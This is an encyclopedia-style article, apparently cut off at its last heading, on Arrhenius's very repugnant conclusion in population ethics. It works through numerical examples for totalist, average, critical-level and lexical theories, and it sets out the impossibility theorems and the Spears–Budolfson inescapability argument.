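# The Very Repugnant Conclusion in Population Ethics

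## From Parfit's repugnant conclusion to Arrhenius's stronger one, 1984 to 2003

The very repugnant conclusion is a claim in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices about how many people will exist and how well their lives will go. According to the claim, a world where some people suffer terribly and a large enough number of others have lives barely worth living is better than a world where everyone flourishes. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named it in *The very repugnant conclusion* (2003). It strengthens the repugnant conclusion, which the British philosopher Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and which involves no lives of suffering. Both conclusions follow from totalism, the view that one population is better than another if and only if its sum of welfare is greater. Several rival theories avoid both conclusions but have drawbacks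 of their own.

### Welfare and the ranking of populations

A population axiology is a theory that ranks populations as better or worse when the number of people and their welfare both vary. A population is a finite set of lives, and welfare is how good a whole life is for the person who lives it. In his doctoral thesis, *Future Generations*, Arrhenius (2000) separates welfare from the contributive value of a life, meaning the difference the life makes to the value of its population. For a totalist the two are the same. On other theories a life can be good for the person living it and still make the population worse, and most attempts to avoid the repugnant conclusion rely on this distinction.

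The zero point on the welfare scale is a neutral life, which is as good for the person living it as something that makes her neither better nor worse off. For a hedonist, who measures welfare in pleasure and pain, an example of such a thing is an experience that is neither pleasant nor painful. Lives above the neutral level are worth living, and lives below it are bad for the people who have them. A barely positive life is just above neutral, so it is by stipulation slightly good for the person living it. Parfit described two ways a life could be barely positive: its ecstasies might just make up for its agonies, or it might be drab throughout. He asked his readers to picture the drab kind. Arrhenius adds very short lives, such as those of fairly happy children who die after a few years.

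Comparisons between populations hold other things equal, so differences in liberty, justice or desert do not affect them. The example that follows uses numerical sums of welfare, which require welfare to have a zero and a unit. Arrhenius's own conditions assume much less. They require only that lives can be ordered, at least partly, from worse to better, and that positive welfare can be distinguished from negative welfare.

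### Parfit's conclusion and the case for accepting it

Suppose population A contains 1,000 people, each with welfare +100, for a total of 100,000. A second population contains N people, each with welfare +1. Totalism ranks the second population above A if N exceeds 100,000. However large and happy the first population is, enough barely positive lives have a greater total, provided that there is no largest possible population. Totalism therefore implies the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of excellent lives, some larger population of barely positive lives is better.

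Parfit stated the repugnant conclusion only for populations of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, because he expected many people to accept that extra people matter when a population is small. Arrhenius's later wording drops this minimum, so it also covers a population of 1,000. The underlying point goes back to the nineteenth century, when, as Arrhenius notes, Henry Sidgwick saw that a utilitarian who counts total happiness should want population to grow past the point where average happiness is highest.

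Arrhenius (2013) reports in the encyclopedia entry *Repugnant Conclusion* that most philosophers reject the repugnant conclusion. A minority accept it, and one of the best reasons to do so is Parfit's own mere addition paradox. Its first step adds people to A whose lives are worth living, though less good than those in A. This does not seem to make things worse. The second step gives everyone the same welfare, slightly above the new average, which improves the total, the average and equality. The resulting population is larger than A and seems better, though everyone in it is worse off than the people in A. Repeating the two steps eventually leads to lives barely worth living. Someone who is more confident in the steps than in the repugnance of the conclusion should therefore accept the conclusion.

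Torbjörn Tännsjö, Richard Hare and Jesper Ryberg defend it differently, in passages that Arrhenius quotes and criticizes in his thesis. They suggest that ordinary life in rich countries may be only a little above neutral. If that is right, people in a vast population with barely positive lives would live roughly as comfortable people do now, and such a population would no longer seem horrifying.

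Arrhenius replies that the objection is to ranking such a population above one with very high welfare, not that the population is horrible in itself. Even if everyone alive today is just above neutral, raising all of them to very high welfare still seems better than multiplying their number at their present level. He also points out that Tännsjö's hedonism gives positive welfare to a life consisting of one minute of slight happiness. Enough of those lives would then outrank any population living as people in rich countries do, wherever on the scale those people are. This second reply seems decisive against the argument from ordinary lives, though it does not refute the mere addition argument. Even if the argument from ordinary lives succeeded, it could reassure people only about lives near zero, not about a larger population that also contains lives far below zero.

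### Arrhenius's definition

Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, restates the definition from his 2003 paper, where it served as a condition in an impossibility theorem. Take any population whose members all have the same very high welfare. Take also any number of lives with very negative welfare. Then, other things being equal, there is a population made up of those terrible lives together with barely positive lives that is better than the excellent population. In symbols, with A for the excellent lives, B for the terrible ones and C for the barely positive ones:

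For every A and every B, there is a C such that B ∪ C is better than A.

In the running example, A is still 1,000 people at +100. The rival population now has 1,000 people at −100 and N people at +1. Its sum is N − 100,000, so totalism ranks it above A once N exceeds 200,000. The first 100,000 lives at +1 cancel the suffering in the sum, and the next 100,000 match A's total welfare.

The order of the quantifiers matters. A and B come first, so the size of C can depend on both. If the number of people at −100 doubles to 2,000, then 200,001 barely positive lives are no longer enough, but 300,001 are. No single number of barely positive lives outweighs every quantity of suffering, and the conclusion does not require one. A theory avoids the conclusion if there is even one excellent population and one set of terrible lives for which no number of barely positive lives makes the mixture better.

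Avoiding the very repugnant conclusion demands less of a theory than avoiding Parfit's, because any theory that avoids Parfit's conclusion also avoids Arrhenius's. Suppose someone accepts that 1,000 people at −100 and 200,001 people at +1 are together better than A. Raising all of these people to +2 benefits everyone and makes them equal, so it must be an improvement. Arrhenius calls the principle behind this step as uncontroversial as anything in the field. The new population contains 201,001 barely positive lives and no suffering. If it is better than the mixture, and the mixture is better than A, then it is better than A. The same reasoning works for any excellent population, so anyone who accepts the very repugnant conclusion must also accept the repugnant conclusion.

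The reverse does not hold, which is why the stronger conclusion is useful in argument. A philosopher who accepts Parfit's conclusion can dismiss any objection that assumes it is false, but may still be unwilling to accept 1,000 lives of torment.

### Giving suffering more weight

Arrhenius suggests that someone might accept the first conclusion but reject the second by giving more moral weight to suffering than to positive welfare. Whether this works depends on the kind of weight they give.

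If each unit of negative welfare counts k times as much as a unit of positive welfare, the rival is worth N − 100,000k and beats A once N exceeds 100,000 + 100,000k. With k at 1, the threshold is 200,000, as before. It rises to 1.1 million with k at 10 and 100.1 million with k at 1,000. The threshold stays finite however large k is, and the conclusion allows N to be as large as necessary. Extra weight of this sort therefore only raises the number of barely positive lives needed to outweigh the torment.

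Total prioritarianism also implies the very repugnant conclusion. Prioritarians hold that a gain in welfare matters more the worse off its recipient is, and the total version applies a diminishing scale to each person's welfare before adding. Suppose the scale counts a life at +1 as 1, a life at +100 as 50 and a life at −100 as −300. A is now worth 50,000 and the terrible lives −300,000, so the rival is better when N exceeds 350,000. Compared with totalism, the scale raises the number of lives at +1 needed for the very repugnant conclusion in this case but lowers the number needed for Parfit's, since 50,001 people at +1 now outweigh A when nobody suffers.

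To block the conclusion, a theory must keep the sum of small goods from outweighing the suffering. One way is lexical priority, on which any amount of terrible suffering outranks any amount of positive welfare. Combined with totalism for cases without suffering, it implies Parfit's conclusion but avoids Arrhenius's, as Arrhenius's remark describes. It is also severe, since a billion lives at +100 could not make up for one at −100. Arrhenius challenges views that allow no such trade by comparing two futures. In the first, billions of billions of people have excellent lives and a tiny fraction have very bad ones. In the second, all of them have lives barely worth living. He does not find the first clearly worse.

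The other way is to cap the value of positive welfare while leaving the badness of suffering uncapped. Let a positive sum P be worth 150,000 × P/(P + 50,000), which rises with P but never reaches 150,000. A is still worth 100,000, and a population of N people at +1 is worth more whenever N is above 100,000, so Parfit's conclusion still follows. But if the rival population also includes 1,000 people at −100, its value stays below 50,000 for every N, so A is better and the very repugnant conclusion is false under this formula.

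Parfit had already examined this combination in 1984. He considered a limit on the value of extra happy lives within any period, then asked whether the badness of suffering could also have a limit. He compared a hell in which ten people suffer agony for fifty years with one in which ten million people suffer equally great agony for fifty years less a day. Parfit thought the second plainly worse on balance and concluded that the badness of suffering has no limit. A limit would mean that further agony hardly matters beyond some point, which he found much less plausible than the repugnant conclusion itself. He also held that when a life is not worth living, other people's happiness does not reduce the badness of the suffering in it.

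These two claims, that the good has a ceiling and the bad has none, are enough to avoid the very repugnant conclusion, which was named nineteen years later, but Parfit gave the combination up. If the proportion of sufferers stays fixed while a population grows, the bad eventually outweighs the good, however rare the sufferers are. With the cap above, a population with one person at −100 for every million at +100 becomes worse than no population when it contains 1,501 sufferers and about 1.5 billion people who flourish. Parfit's own case had one sufferer in ten billion. Because his ceiling applied to each period separately, it also implied what he called the absurd conclusion, that the same lives would be very bad if they all fell within one century and very good if they were spread over many.

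Parfit then tried setting a level below which lives, though worth living, do not make an outcome better. If that level is above +1, the N lives in the example add nothing, so the rival outcome can never be better. But then a future with ten billion people just below the level for each sufferer would be worse than a future with nobody in it. Minimalist views, on which nothing counts as an independent good, also deny that the N lives can make up for the torment.

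### Average, variable-value and critical-level views

Average utilitarianism ranks populations by welfare per person. A's average is 100, while the rival's is (N − 100,000)/(N + 1,000), which is below 1 for every N, so A is always better. This result assumes that nobody else exists, since people who exist under either option would count in both averages.

Concern for suffering plays no part in this result. The average view would rank A above the N barely positive lives even if no one suffered, and it has bad implications about suffering in other cases. Arrhenius points out that it ranks millions of people in torment above one person in constant torture, as long as the millions' torment is slightly milder. The view also implies that adding people with negative welfare can be better than adding people with positive welfare, other things being equal. Arrhenius named this the sadistic conclusion.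 For example, adding 1,000 people at +1 to A lowers the average to 50.5, while adding 100 people at −100 lowers it only to about 82.

Erik Carlson argued that some instances of the sadistic conclusion are not absurd, because adding one person whose life is just below neutral to a large flourishing population could be better than adding an enormous number of people with barely positive lives. Arrhenius suspects that this argument appeals to people because they tend to think of barely positive lives as bad for those who live them. Even if Carlson is right, his case is mild and does little to defend a preference for 100 people in torment.

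Variable-value views aim for a compromise in which the number of people matters a great deal in small populations and very little in large ones. In the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's version, a population's value is its average welfare multiplied by a damped headcount, 1 + d + d² and so on, with one term for each person and d between 0 and 1. The damped headcount stays below 1/(1 − d) however many people there are, so the limit is 100 when d is 0.99. A then has a value of just under 10,000, while the rival, whose average welfare is below 1, has a value below 100.

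Much weaker damping reverses the verdict on these 1,000 people. With d at 0.999999, the headcount can approach a million, so A is worth about 99,950 and a rival with a million people at +1 is worth about 569,000. The theory still avoids the very repugnant conclusion, which requires that every A have a better rival. If A has 20,000 people at +100, it is worth about 1.98 million, and the rival cannot match that with any N. Ng's view does, however, imply the sadistic conclusion. In Arrhenius's example, with d at 0.9 and one existing person at 100, adding one person at −1 leaves a value of about 94, while adding two people at +1 leaves about 92.

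Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson proposed critical-level utilitarianism, which subtracts a fixed positive amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare before summing. If the critical level is 2, A is worth 1,000 × 98, or 98,000. In the rival population, each person at −100 contributes −102 and each person at +1 contributes −1, so the total starts at −102,000 and falls as N grows. The original example therefore no longer yields the conclusion.

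The problem returns if the lives at +1 are replaced with lives at +3. Each of these contributes +1, so the rival beats A when N − 102,000 exceeds 98,000, or when N exceeds 200,000, the same threshold as under totalism. A defender can answer that +3 is no longer barely positive, or can raise the critical level until the lives just above it are good enough for the trade to seem tolerable. But with every increase, more lives that are worth living fall below the critical level, and adding them counts as a loss.

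That loss produces the sadistic conclusion. With the critical level at 2, adding one person at −100 changes the total by −102, while adding 200 people at +1 changes it by −200. The theory therefore ranks adding one life of torment above adding 200 lives worth living. The same holds for larger amounts of suffering. For example, adding 1,000 people at −100 counts as a smaller loss than adding 102,001 people at +1. Arrhenius calls the general result the very sadistic conclusion, on which adding any number of people who suffer, however badly, counts as better than adding some large enough group of people whose lives are worth living.

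Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson also offered a version with a range of critical levels, on which one population is better than another of a different size only if it is better at every level in the range. If the range runs from 0 to 2, the original rival is better than A at level 0 when N exceeds 200,000, but A is better at level 2. Neither is then better overall, so the very repugnant conclusion does not follow. This version also avoids the sadistic conclusion, but it does not support the opposite judgment that adding 200 people at +1 is better than adding one person at −100. Arrhenius accepts that some populations may be impossible to rank against each other, for instance when one has more liberty and the other more welfare. He sees no reason for that here, where the two options differ only in how many people there are and how well their lives go.

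## Arrhenius's impossibility theorems and the assumption behind them

An impossibility theorem in population ethics is a proof that no population axiology satisfies all of a given set of adequacy conditions, which are principles that any acceptable axiology should satisfy. Several philosophers and economists had published such theorems, and Arrhenius noticed that every set included a condition ruling out Parfit's repugnant conclusion. Tännsjö, Hare and Ryberg accepted that conclusion, so they could drop that condition and keep the others. In 2003 Arrhenius replaced it with a weaker condition that rules out only the very repugnant conclusion. The new theorem is a problem even for people who accept Parfit's conclusion, unless they also accept the very repugnant conclusion.

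### The conditions of the 2003 theorem

The theorem has four other conditions. Under Egalitarian Dominance, a population whose members all have the same welfare is better than a population of the same size in which everyone is worse off. Under Dominance Addition, a population does not become worse when everyone in it gains and new people with lives worth living join them.

The remaining two conditions concern losses to one person and gains to others. Under Non-Elitism, raising enough worse-off people to a well-off person's new level can compensate for a slight loss to that person. If one person falls from +100 to +99, for instance, there must be some number of people whose rise from +1 to +99 would compensate. That number can be enormous, so a theory may heavily favour the best-off and still satisfy the condition.

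General Non-Extreme Priority says that a slight loss to one person, however badly off, can be compensated by raising enough other people from barely positive lives to excellent ones. If someone in torment falls from −99 to −100, some number of people rising from +3 to +100 must be enough to compensate. A theory that satisfies this condition may give the sufferer a million times as much weight as the others, but not infinitely more.

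Teruji Thomas (2016), in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, writes these conditions in a compact notation. Consecutive integers stand for welfare levels, with 0 as neutral, 1 to 3 as barely positive, and A and above as excellent. Neighbouring levels differ by about as much welfare as someone gets from eating a gram of chocolate. The expression n[w] means n people at level w, P ≺ Q means that P is worse than Q, and P ≾ Q means that Q is at least as good as P.

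| Condition | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Egalitarian Dominance | n[x] ≺ n[y] whenever x < y |
| Dominance Addition | m[y] ≾ m[x] + n[z] whenever x > y and z > 0 |
| General Non-Elitism | For all x and z with x > z + 1, there is a number G such that, for every population R, R + [x] + G[z] ≾ R + [x−1] + G[x−1] |
| General Non-Extreme Priority | For every z, there is a number G such that, for every population P, every x ≥ A and every y from 1 to 3, P + [z] + G[y] ≾ P + [z−1] + G[x] |

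Thomas uses a general form of Non-Elitism, in which the unaffected people, R, can have any level of welfare. In the narrower form, their welfare must lie between z and x. The proof needs the general form because the unaffected people in its last step include people in torment, whose welfare is far below that range.

### The proof

The argument starts with n people at level A, and the terrible lives can be any number m at any negative level z. In the running example, n and m are both 1,000, A is +100, and z is −100. A realistic scale would have far more than 100 slight steps between a neutral life and an excellent one, but the argument would be the same.

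The first step gives everyone in the excellent population a little more welfare, which is an improvement by Egalitarian Dominance:

n[A] ≺ n[A+1]

Next, these people gain a little more, to +102 in the example, and a large number of people at +1 join them. Dominance Addition guarantees that this is no worse. The newcomers form three groups, of sizes m, B and C, whose purpose becomes clear in the later steps:

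n[A+1] ≾ n[A+2] + m[1] + B[1] + C[1]

The third step introduces the suffering. The m newcomers fall from +1 to z while the B newcomers rise to A+2. General Non-Extreme Priority covers only a slight loss to one person, so Thomas applies it repeatedly. In the example, each of 1,000 people falls by 101 levels, which takes 101,000 applications. Each application raises another group of people to an excellent life, and B is the total size of these groups:

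n[A+2] + m[1] + B[1] + C[1] ≾ n[A+2] + m[z] + B[A+2] + C[1]

Finally, everyone with an excellent life comes down to +3, and the C people rise from +1 to +3. General Non-Elitism licenses this, again through repeated slight losses. Anyone raised at one stage must come down with the others at the next, so C can become very large:

n[A+2] + m[z] + B[A+2] + C[1] ≾ m[z] + (n + B + C)[3]

By transitivity, the last population is better than the first. The last population contains the chosen terrible lives and n + B + C barely positive ones, so this ranking is the very repugnant conclusion.

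Under totalism, the numbers required are fairly modest. The 1,000 people who fall from +1 to −100 lose 101 each, and 1,000 people rising from +1 to +102 gain as much. The 2,000 people then at +102 together lose 198,000 when they fall to +3. Since each of the C people gains 2, C must be 99,000. The final population has 1,000 people at −100 and 101,000 at +3, for a total of 203,000, compared with 100,000 at the start. A theory that gives more weight to the people in torment requires a larger B, and therefore a larger C, but both remain finite.

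The last two steps add no people. They turn a sufficiently large population at +1 into one that contains torment and is at least as good. Someone who accepts Parfit's conclusion in the form that every sufficiently large population at +1 is better than A, but rejects Arrhenius's conclusion, must therefore reject a claim about how to weigh gains and losses among a fixed number of people.

### What each theory gives up

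Totalism and total prioritarianism satisfy all four conditions and so imply the very repugnant conclusion. Average utilitarianism ranks populations of the same size as totalism does, so it can violate only Dominance Addition. In the example, adding 101,000 people at +1 lowers the average from 101 to about 2, even though everyone who already existed gains. Ng's variable-value view and critical-level utilitarianism also violate the condition. With a critical level of 2, the same step lowers the total from 99,000 to −1,000.

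Thomas notes that Arrhenius usually states Dominance Addition in a weaker form, which requires only that the original population not be better than the enlarged one. The proof then shows only that A is not at least as good as the mixture, not that the mixture is better. A view with a range of critical levels from 0 to 5 satisfies the weaker form and implies this result, because it leaves A and the mixture unranked. That is not enough for Arrhenius's avoidance condition, which requires some excellent population to be at least as good as the mixture.

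Capping the value of happiness, as Parfit considered in 1984, means giving up General Non-Extreme Priority. Under the formula with a cap of 150,000, once background positive welfare exceeds 7.5 billion, all further happiness together is worth less than 1. Raising any number of people to excellent lives then cannot make up for a one-unit loss to someone in torment. Views that give extreme suffering lexical priority also reject General Non-Extreme Priority.

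### Replacing Dominance Addition

Dominance Addition is the most controversial of the four. An egalitarian might object that adding many people who are worse off than everyone else creates inequality, and that small gains to the people already there do not make up for it. Arrhenius (2009), in *One more axiological impossibility theorem*, replaced it with Weak Non-Sadism, and he published an expanded version of the proof in 2011. Under this condition, there is some number of terrible lives such that adding them is never better than adding people with lives worth living, however many of those there are. In symbols, there is a number D such that, for every P, every m and every x above 0:

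P + D[Z] ≾ P + m[x]

Here Z is an abominable level of welfare. The condition is hard to deny, since D can be a trillion. But critical-level utilitarianism violates it by implying the very sadistic conclusion, and average utilitarianism violates it when the existing population is large and flourishing. These views therefore do not escape the new theorem, though the theorem does avoid the objection of critics who object only to Dominance Addition.

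The replacement requires a slightly stronger avoidance condition. The condition now concerns additions to a background population, meaning people who exist with the same welfare whichever option is chosen. For every background population, there must be some excellent lives and some terrible lives such that adding the excellent ones is at least as good as adding the terrible ones together with any number of barely positive lives.

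Thomas found a mistake in the proof. Its early steps show that, with a suitable background of people at +3, adding enough further people at +3 is better than adding n people with excellent lives. The proof then introduces suffering by lowering m of the added people to z, and General Non-Extreme Priority requires raising B others from +3 to A to compensate. These B excellent lives have to appear on both sides of the final comparison, so they become part of the background. But B depends on how many people suffer and how badly, so the background does too.

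Arrhenius had claimed that a single background would work for every choice of terrible lives, but the proof establishes only that each choice has some background that works. Thomas thinks this corrected result is not much less repugnant, and that seems right, since it still allows any amount of torment. The theorem can also be repaired by strengthening the avoidance condition to require that the same terrible lives serve for every background. Elliott Thornley (2021) states the condition this way in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology* and still considers it compelling.

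### Finitely many slight steps

Both proofs go from excellent lives to barely positive ones, and from barely positive lives to terrible ones, by a finite number of slight losses. They therefore rely on Finite Fine-Grainedness, the assumption that a finite series of slight differences connects any two welfare levels. Arrhenius thought it more likely than not that only finitely many levels lie between any two. He argued that if welfare is instead continuous, one can still choose a finite series of levels as closely spaced as the proof requires.

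Carlson (2015) replies in *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics* that neither argument is enough. Suppose a pair of integers (h, l) represents a life's welfare, where h measures higher goods, such as autonomy and love, and l measures lower goods, such as sensual pleasure. Of two lives, the one with more h has higher welfare, and l matters only when h is equal. Every welfare level then has a next one up. For example, (1, 2) comes directly after (1, 1). But infinitely many levels lie between (1, 1) and (2, 1), so no finite number of single steps in l leads from one to the other.

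Thomas also questions the assumption in *Some Possibilities in Population Axiology* (2018), and he and Carlson use welfare of this kind to construct axiologies that escape the theorems. The version that Thornley calls Lexical Totalism adds up h and l separately across a population and compares the sums of h first. Let an excellent life be (1, 0), a terrible life (−1, 0) and a barely positive life (0, 1). Then 1,000 excellent lives sum to (1000, 0), while 1,000 terrible lives and N barely positive ones sum to (−1000, N). The excellent population is better for every N, even without the terrible lives in the other population.

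Lexical Totalism nevertheless satisfies all four conditions of the 2003 theorem as informally stated. The proof fails at its last step, where people with excellent lives are lowered to +3. Non-Elitism requires only that slight losses can be compensated, and on this view a slight loss never reduces h, so repeated applications of the condition cannot take anyone from an excellent life to a barely positive one.

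Thornley supports the idea that welfare could really have this structure with a thought experiment by the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a soul must choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and that of an oyster with mild pleasures, which can last as long as the soul likes. Many people think that each extra day improves the oyster's life by the same small amount, but that no number of days would make it as good as Haydn's.

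On the other side, taking a minute off a good life or adding a minor pain seems to make only a slight difference, and enough such changes could make any life terrible. Autonomy, love and meaning also seem to come in degrees. Defenders of lexical views reply that what matters most may be whether a life is meaningful at all, or whether it has several goods together. This is possible, but then some small change in a life must cause a large drop in welfare, and it is hard to see which change that would be.

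Carlson adds that Arrhenius assumes more than he admitted even in calling some differences "slight". Arrhenius held that his theorems need only an ordering of lives from worse to better, but calling a difference slight also requires being able to compare the sizes of differences.

### Objections to the lexical escape

Thornley responds by proving the theorems again without the assumption. Even if welfare has gaps, the probability of falling across a gap can rise by tiny amounts. His new version of Non-Elitism therefore concerns a small increase in one person's risk of a loss, and requires only that benefits to enough worse-off people can make up for it. The increase could be as small as one in 10^100. If a coin had this chance of landing heads, and someone had flipped it a billion times a second since the Big Bang, the chance that it had ever landed heads would still be below one in 10^73.

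Suppose benefits to r people can always make up for an increase of 1/k in the risk of the loss. After k such increases, the loss is certain and k × r people have benefited. By transitivity, benefits to that many people make up for the certain loss, as the original condition requires. Thornley changes General Non-Extreme Priority in the same way, and both of Arrhenius's theorems then hold for choices under risk.

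If Lexical Totalism is extended to risk by taking expected values of h and l, it must reject the new Non-Elitism. A one in 10^100 chance that one person will lose some autonomy then outweighs any amount of extra pleasure for any number of people. This is a serious problem, because every real choice carries risks of that size. The argument does not show that lexical rankings are inconsistent when outcomes are certain, but a theory that applied only to such cases would be of no practical use.

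A different objection applies even without risk. In any finite series of lives running from excellent to barely positive, a lexical view implies that, for some neighbouring pair of levels, no number of lives at the lower level is better than a single life at the higher one. Either the single life is better than any number of the slightly worse lives, or the two options cannot be ranked. Thornley presents this problem in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology* (2022) but argues that Archimedean views, on which enough of a lesser good can always outweigh a greater one, face a similar problem near the neutral level. On these views, for example, no number of slightly bad lives is better than one neutral life, though the difference between a slightly bad life and a neutral one is small.

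Calvin Baker (2024), in *Non-Archimedean population axiologies*, is not persuaded by the comparison. He argues that we should expect a sharp break between bad lives and neutral ones, but that lexical views about suffering need a break between two bad lives. He imagines a series of lives that contain nothing but pain, starting with long agony and ending with one second of barely noticeable pain. Each life is either half a second shorter than the one before or slightly less painful. He finds it implausible that at some point in this series ten billion lives would be no worse than one life that is only slightly worse than each of them.

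Baker therefore holds that enough slightly bad lives are worse than any given number of terrible ones. He then considers a view that is lexical about good lives only, so that some number of excellent lives is better than any number of barely positive lives. Enough barely positive lives can outweigh any number of slightly bad ones, so the excellent lives can outweigh them too. Since enough slightly bad lives are worse than any given number of terrible lives, the same fixed number of excellent lives also outweighs any number of terrible lives. Baker calls this the repugnant elitist conclusion. Someone who adopted such a view to avoid the very repugnant conclusion would gain little, because they would still have to accept that good lives can outweigh unlimited suffering.

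Making the view lexical about both good and bad lives avoids this result, but not a milder form of it. With Lexical Totalism's pairs, one excellent life and ten trillion slightly bad lives sum to (1, −10 trillion), which is better than no population. The remaining option is to deny that any number of barely positive lives can outweigh one slightly bad life. Baker finds this poorly motivated for anyone who thinks that each additional good life makes the world better.

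### Imprecise comparisons

Late in his life, Parfit proposed that populations might be only imprecisely comparable when the quality of the best things in life conflicts with the total amount of welfare. Two populations could then be imprecisely equally good. Because this relation is not transitive, a long series of such comparisons would not lead to the repugnant conclusion. Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, answers that the best things in life could stay the same throughout the series while only the amount of suffering in each life changes. Non-Elitism also compares one person's slight loss with gains at least as large for as many people as necessary, and any imprecision should disappear as their number grows.

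Giving up transitivity does not seem to help either. Arrhenius has reconstructed the theorems in terms of what people ought to choose, without assuming transitivity, and they lead to a situation in which every available action is wrong. He refers readers to his book on population ethics for a fuller treatment. His 2011 paper listed the book as a publication of that year, but his 2022 chapter still listed it as forthcoming.

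## Budolfson and Spears argue that no plausible theory escapes, 2018 onwards

Arrhenius's theorems rest on the judgment that a theory is unacceptable if it implies the very repugnant conclusion. The philosopher Mark Budolfson and the economist Dean Spears argue that this judgment cannot help anyone choose between theories, because every plausible theory implies some version of the conclusion. They first made the argument in a 2018 working paper, *Why the Repugnant Conclusion Is Inescapable*. They then wrote a version for economists, *Repugnant conclusions* (Spears and Budolfson 2021).

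### Adding people to an existing world

Parfit and Arrhenius compared populations with nobody in common: either the excellent lives exist or the rival population does, and there is no one else. Spears and Budolfson allow a background population. With R for these unaffected people, and A, B and C as before for the excellent, terrible and barely positive lives, their unrestricted version of the very repugnant conclusion is:

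For every A and every B, there are a C and an R such that R ∪ B ∪ C is better than R ∪ A.

R may be empty, so any theory that implies Arrhenius's original conclusion also implies this one. The reverse is not true, as average utilitarianism shows most clearly. Suppose ten people at welfare −10 exist either way, and the choice is between adding ten people at 9 and adding 10,000 people at 0.000001.

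| Added to ten people at −10 | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people at 9 | −10 | −0.5 |
| 10,000 people at 0.000001 | −99.99 | about −0.01 |
| 10,000 people at 0.000001 and one at −10 | −109.99 | about −0.011 |
| 10,000 people at −0.4 | −4,100 | about −0.41 |

The average view ranks the barely positive lives above the excellent ones, even when a life of suffering comes with the barely positive lives. Totalism ranks the excellent lives first in every row. The last row, which extends the paper's example, is worse than anything in Parfit's conclusion because the 10,000 people have lives that are bad for them.

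Bill Anglin noticed in 1977 that the average view sometimes leads to Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion in this way, and Arrhenius extended the point to Ng's variable-value view. Spears and Budolfson add lives of suffering to the argument and give a general proof. They also stress that the average view goes wrong in some cases where totalism does not, so neither theory is better simply because it avoids the other's failures.

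### How the proof works

The main condition in the proof is Aggregation. It requires that adding enough people at one welfare level to any population makes the result almost exactly as good as a population of the same size in which everyone has that level. Adding more people can make the difference as small as one likes. The idea is that a small part of a population cannot matter much to the ranking when nearly everyone else shares one welfare level.

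A theory must also satisfy at least one of two "sign axioms", which concern only populations whose members all have the same welfare. According to the first, a population is better than another if it is larger and its members have higher positive welfare. According to the second, any population with positive welfare is better than any population with negative welfare, whatever their sizes.

Theorem 1 states that any ranking implies the unrestricted very repugnant conclusion if it is complete and transitive, ignores who has which life, and satisfies Aggregation and one sign axiom. The running example illustrates this with 1,000 people at +100 as A, 1,000 terrible lives at −100, and a background that is now a million people at +0.5.

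On the average view, adding A to this background gives an average of about 0.599, because the background is so large that the excellent lives have little effect. This outcome is worse than one in which all 1,001,000 people are at +0.6. Adding the terrible lives and six million people at +1 gives an average of about 0.914, because the barely positive lives far outnumber both the background and the terrible lives. This outcome is better than one in which all 7,001,000 people are at +0.9. By the first sign axiom, 7,001,000 people at +0.9 are better than 1,001,000 at +0.6. By transitivity, adding the terrible lives and the barely positive lives is better than adding A.

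Other theories require different numbers, but Aggregation guarantees that large enough numbers exist. If a theory satisfies only the second sign axiom, the proof uses a background slightly below neutral. Adding A then leaves the population equivalent to a population with welfare below zero, while the rival addition brings it above zero. The theorem covers total, average and variable-value utilitarianism, along with their prioritarian and egalitarian counterparts.

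### The theories that escape and the extended version

Critical-level utilitarianism satisfies Aggregation but neither sign axiom. With a critical level of 2, for instance, 1,000 people at +1 contribute a total of −1,000 and ten people at +0.5 contribute −15, so the smaller and worse-off population is better. Adding a background population doesn't change this ranking, because it adds the same amount to both totals.

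Maximin, which ranks populations by their worst-off member, violates Aggregation. So does rank-discounted utilitarianism, which Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber proposed in 2014. It orders people from worst off to best off and gives each person a fixed fraction of the previous person's weight. The worst-off person therefore keeps the same weight however many better-off people are added.

To include these theories, Spears and Budolfson widen the definition again. In the extended very repugnant conclusion, the tiny benefits can go to people who exist anyway, and nobody may receive more than one. However many excellent and terrible lives are chosen, however good or bad those lives are, and however small the benefit is, there is a background population for which adding at least that many terrible lives and giving enough people the benefit is better than adding at least that many excellent lives.

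In an example for critical-level utilitarianism, the background population is 200,001 people at +50. One option adds 1,000 people at +100. The other adds 1,000 people at −100 and raises everyone in the background to +51. Both options result in the same population size, so the critical level does not affect their ranking. Compared with the first option, the second has 200,000 less total welfare among the added people but 200,001 more in the background, so critical-level utilitarianism ranks it as better. Totalism and the average view give the same ranking.

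Maximin compares populations only by their worst-off person, so a single existing person at −200 is enough to produce this kind of result. Maximin ranks raising that person to −199 and adding 1,000 people at −100 above leaving that person at −200 and adding 1,000 people at +100.

Rank-discounted views need a different background population, whose members are slightly worse off than the tormented people being added. Suppose people are ranked from worst off to best off, and each has 99% of the weight of the person before. If about 530 people are at −101, then raising them all to −100 and adding 1,000 people at −100 is better, on such a view, than leaving them as they are and adding 1,000 people at +100.

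Proposition 1 generalizes these cases. It assumes that the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and that making one person better off and nobody worse off is an improvement. It also replaces Aggregation with a weaker condition, under which a gain to everyone in a large enough group can outweigh lowering a fixed number of better-off people to the group's new level. The 2018 paper claims more broadly that incomplete, intransitive and person-affecting theories also imply an extended version of the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

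Spears and Budolfson hold that the extended conclusion differs little in moral importance from the unrestricted one. But the cases above are objectionable for different reasons, if at all. The critical-level case resembles Arrhenius's original, since small gains to comfortable people add up to outweigh torment. Maximin has the opposite problem, because it lets one person's small gain count for more than what happens to everyone else. In the rank-discounted case, the people who gain are in worse torment than anyone the choice would create, and some people might think they should come first. A philosopher could therefore reject the first ranking as repugnant without having to say the same of the third.

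Lexical views violate continuity, so Proposition 1 does not apply to them. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, raise a separate objection to Carlson's pairs of higher and lower goods. Suppose one person enjoys some opera while many others enjoy plenty of muzak and potatoes. On such a view, it would be better if the first person had one more minute of opera and everyone else felt nothing but severe intestinal pain all their lives. This follows only if severe pain counts as a lower bad. A defender can instead count a life of torment as a loss of higher goods, as in the pair (−1, 0), so that the pain outweighs the minute of opera.

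### Whether the background is morally irrelevant

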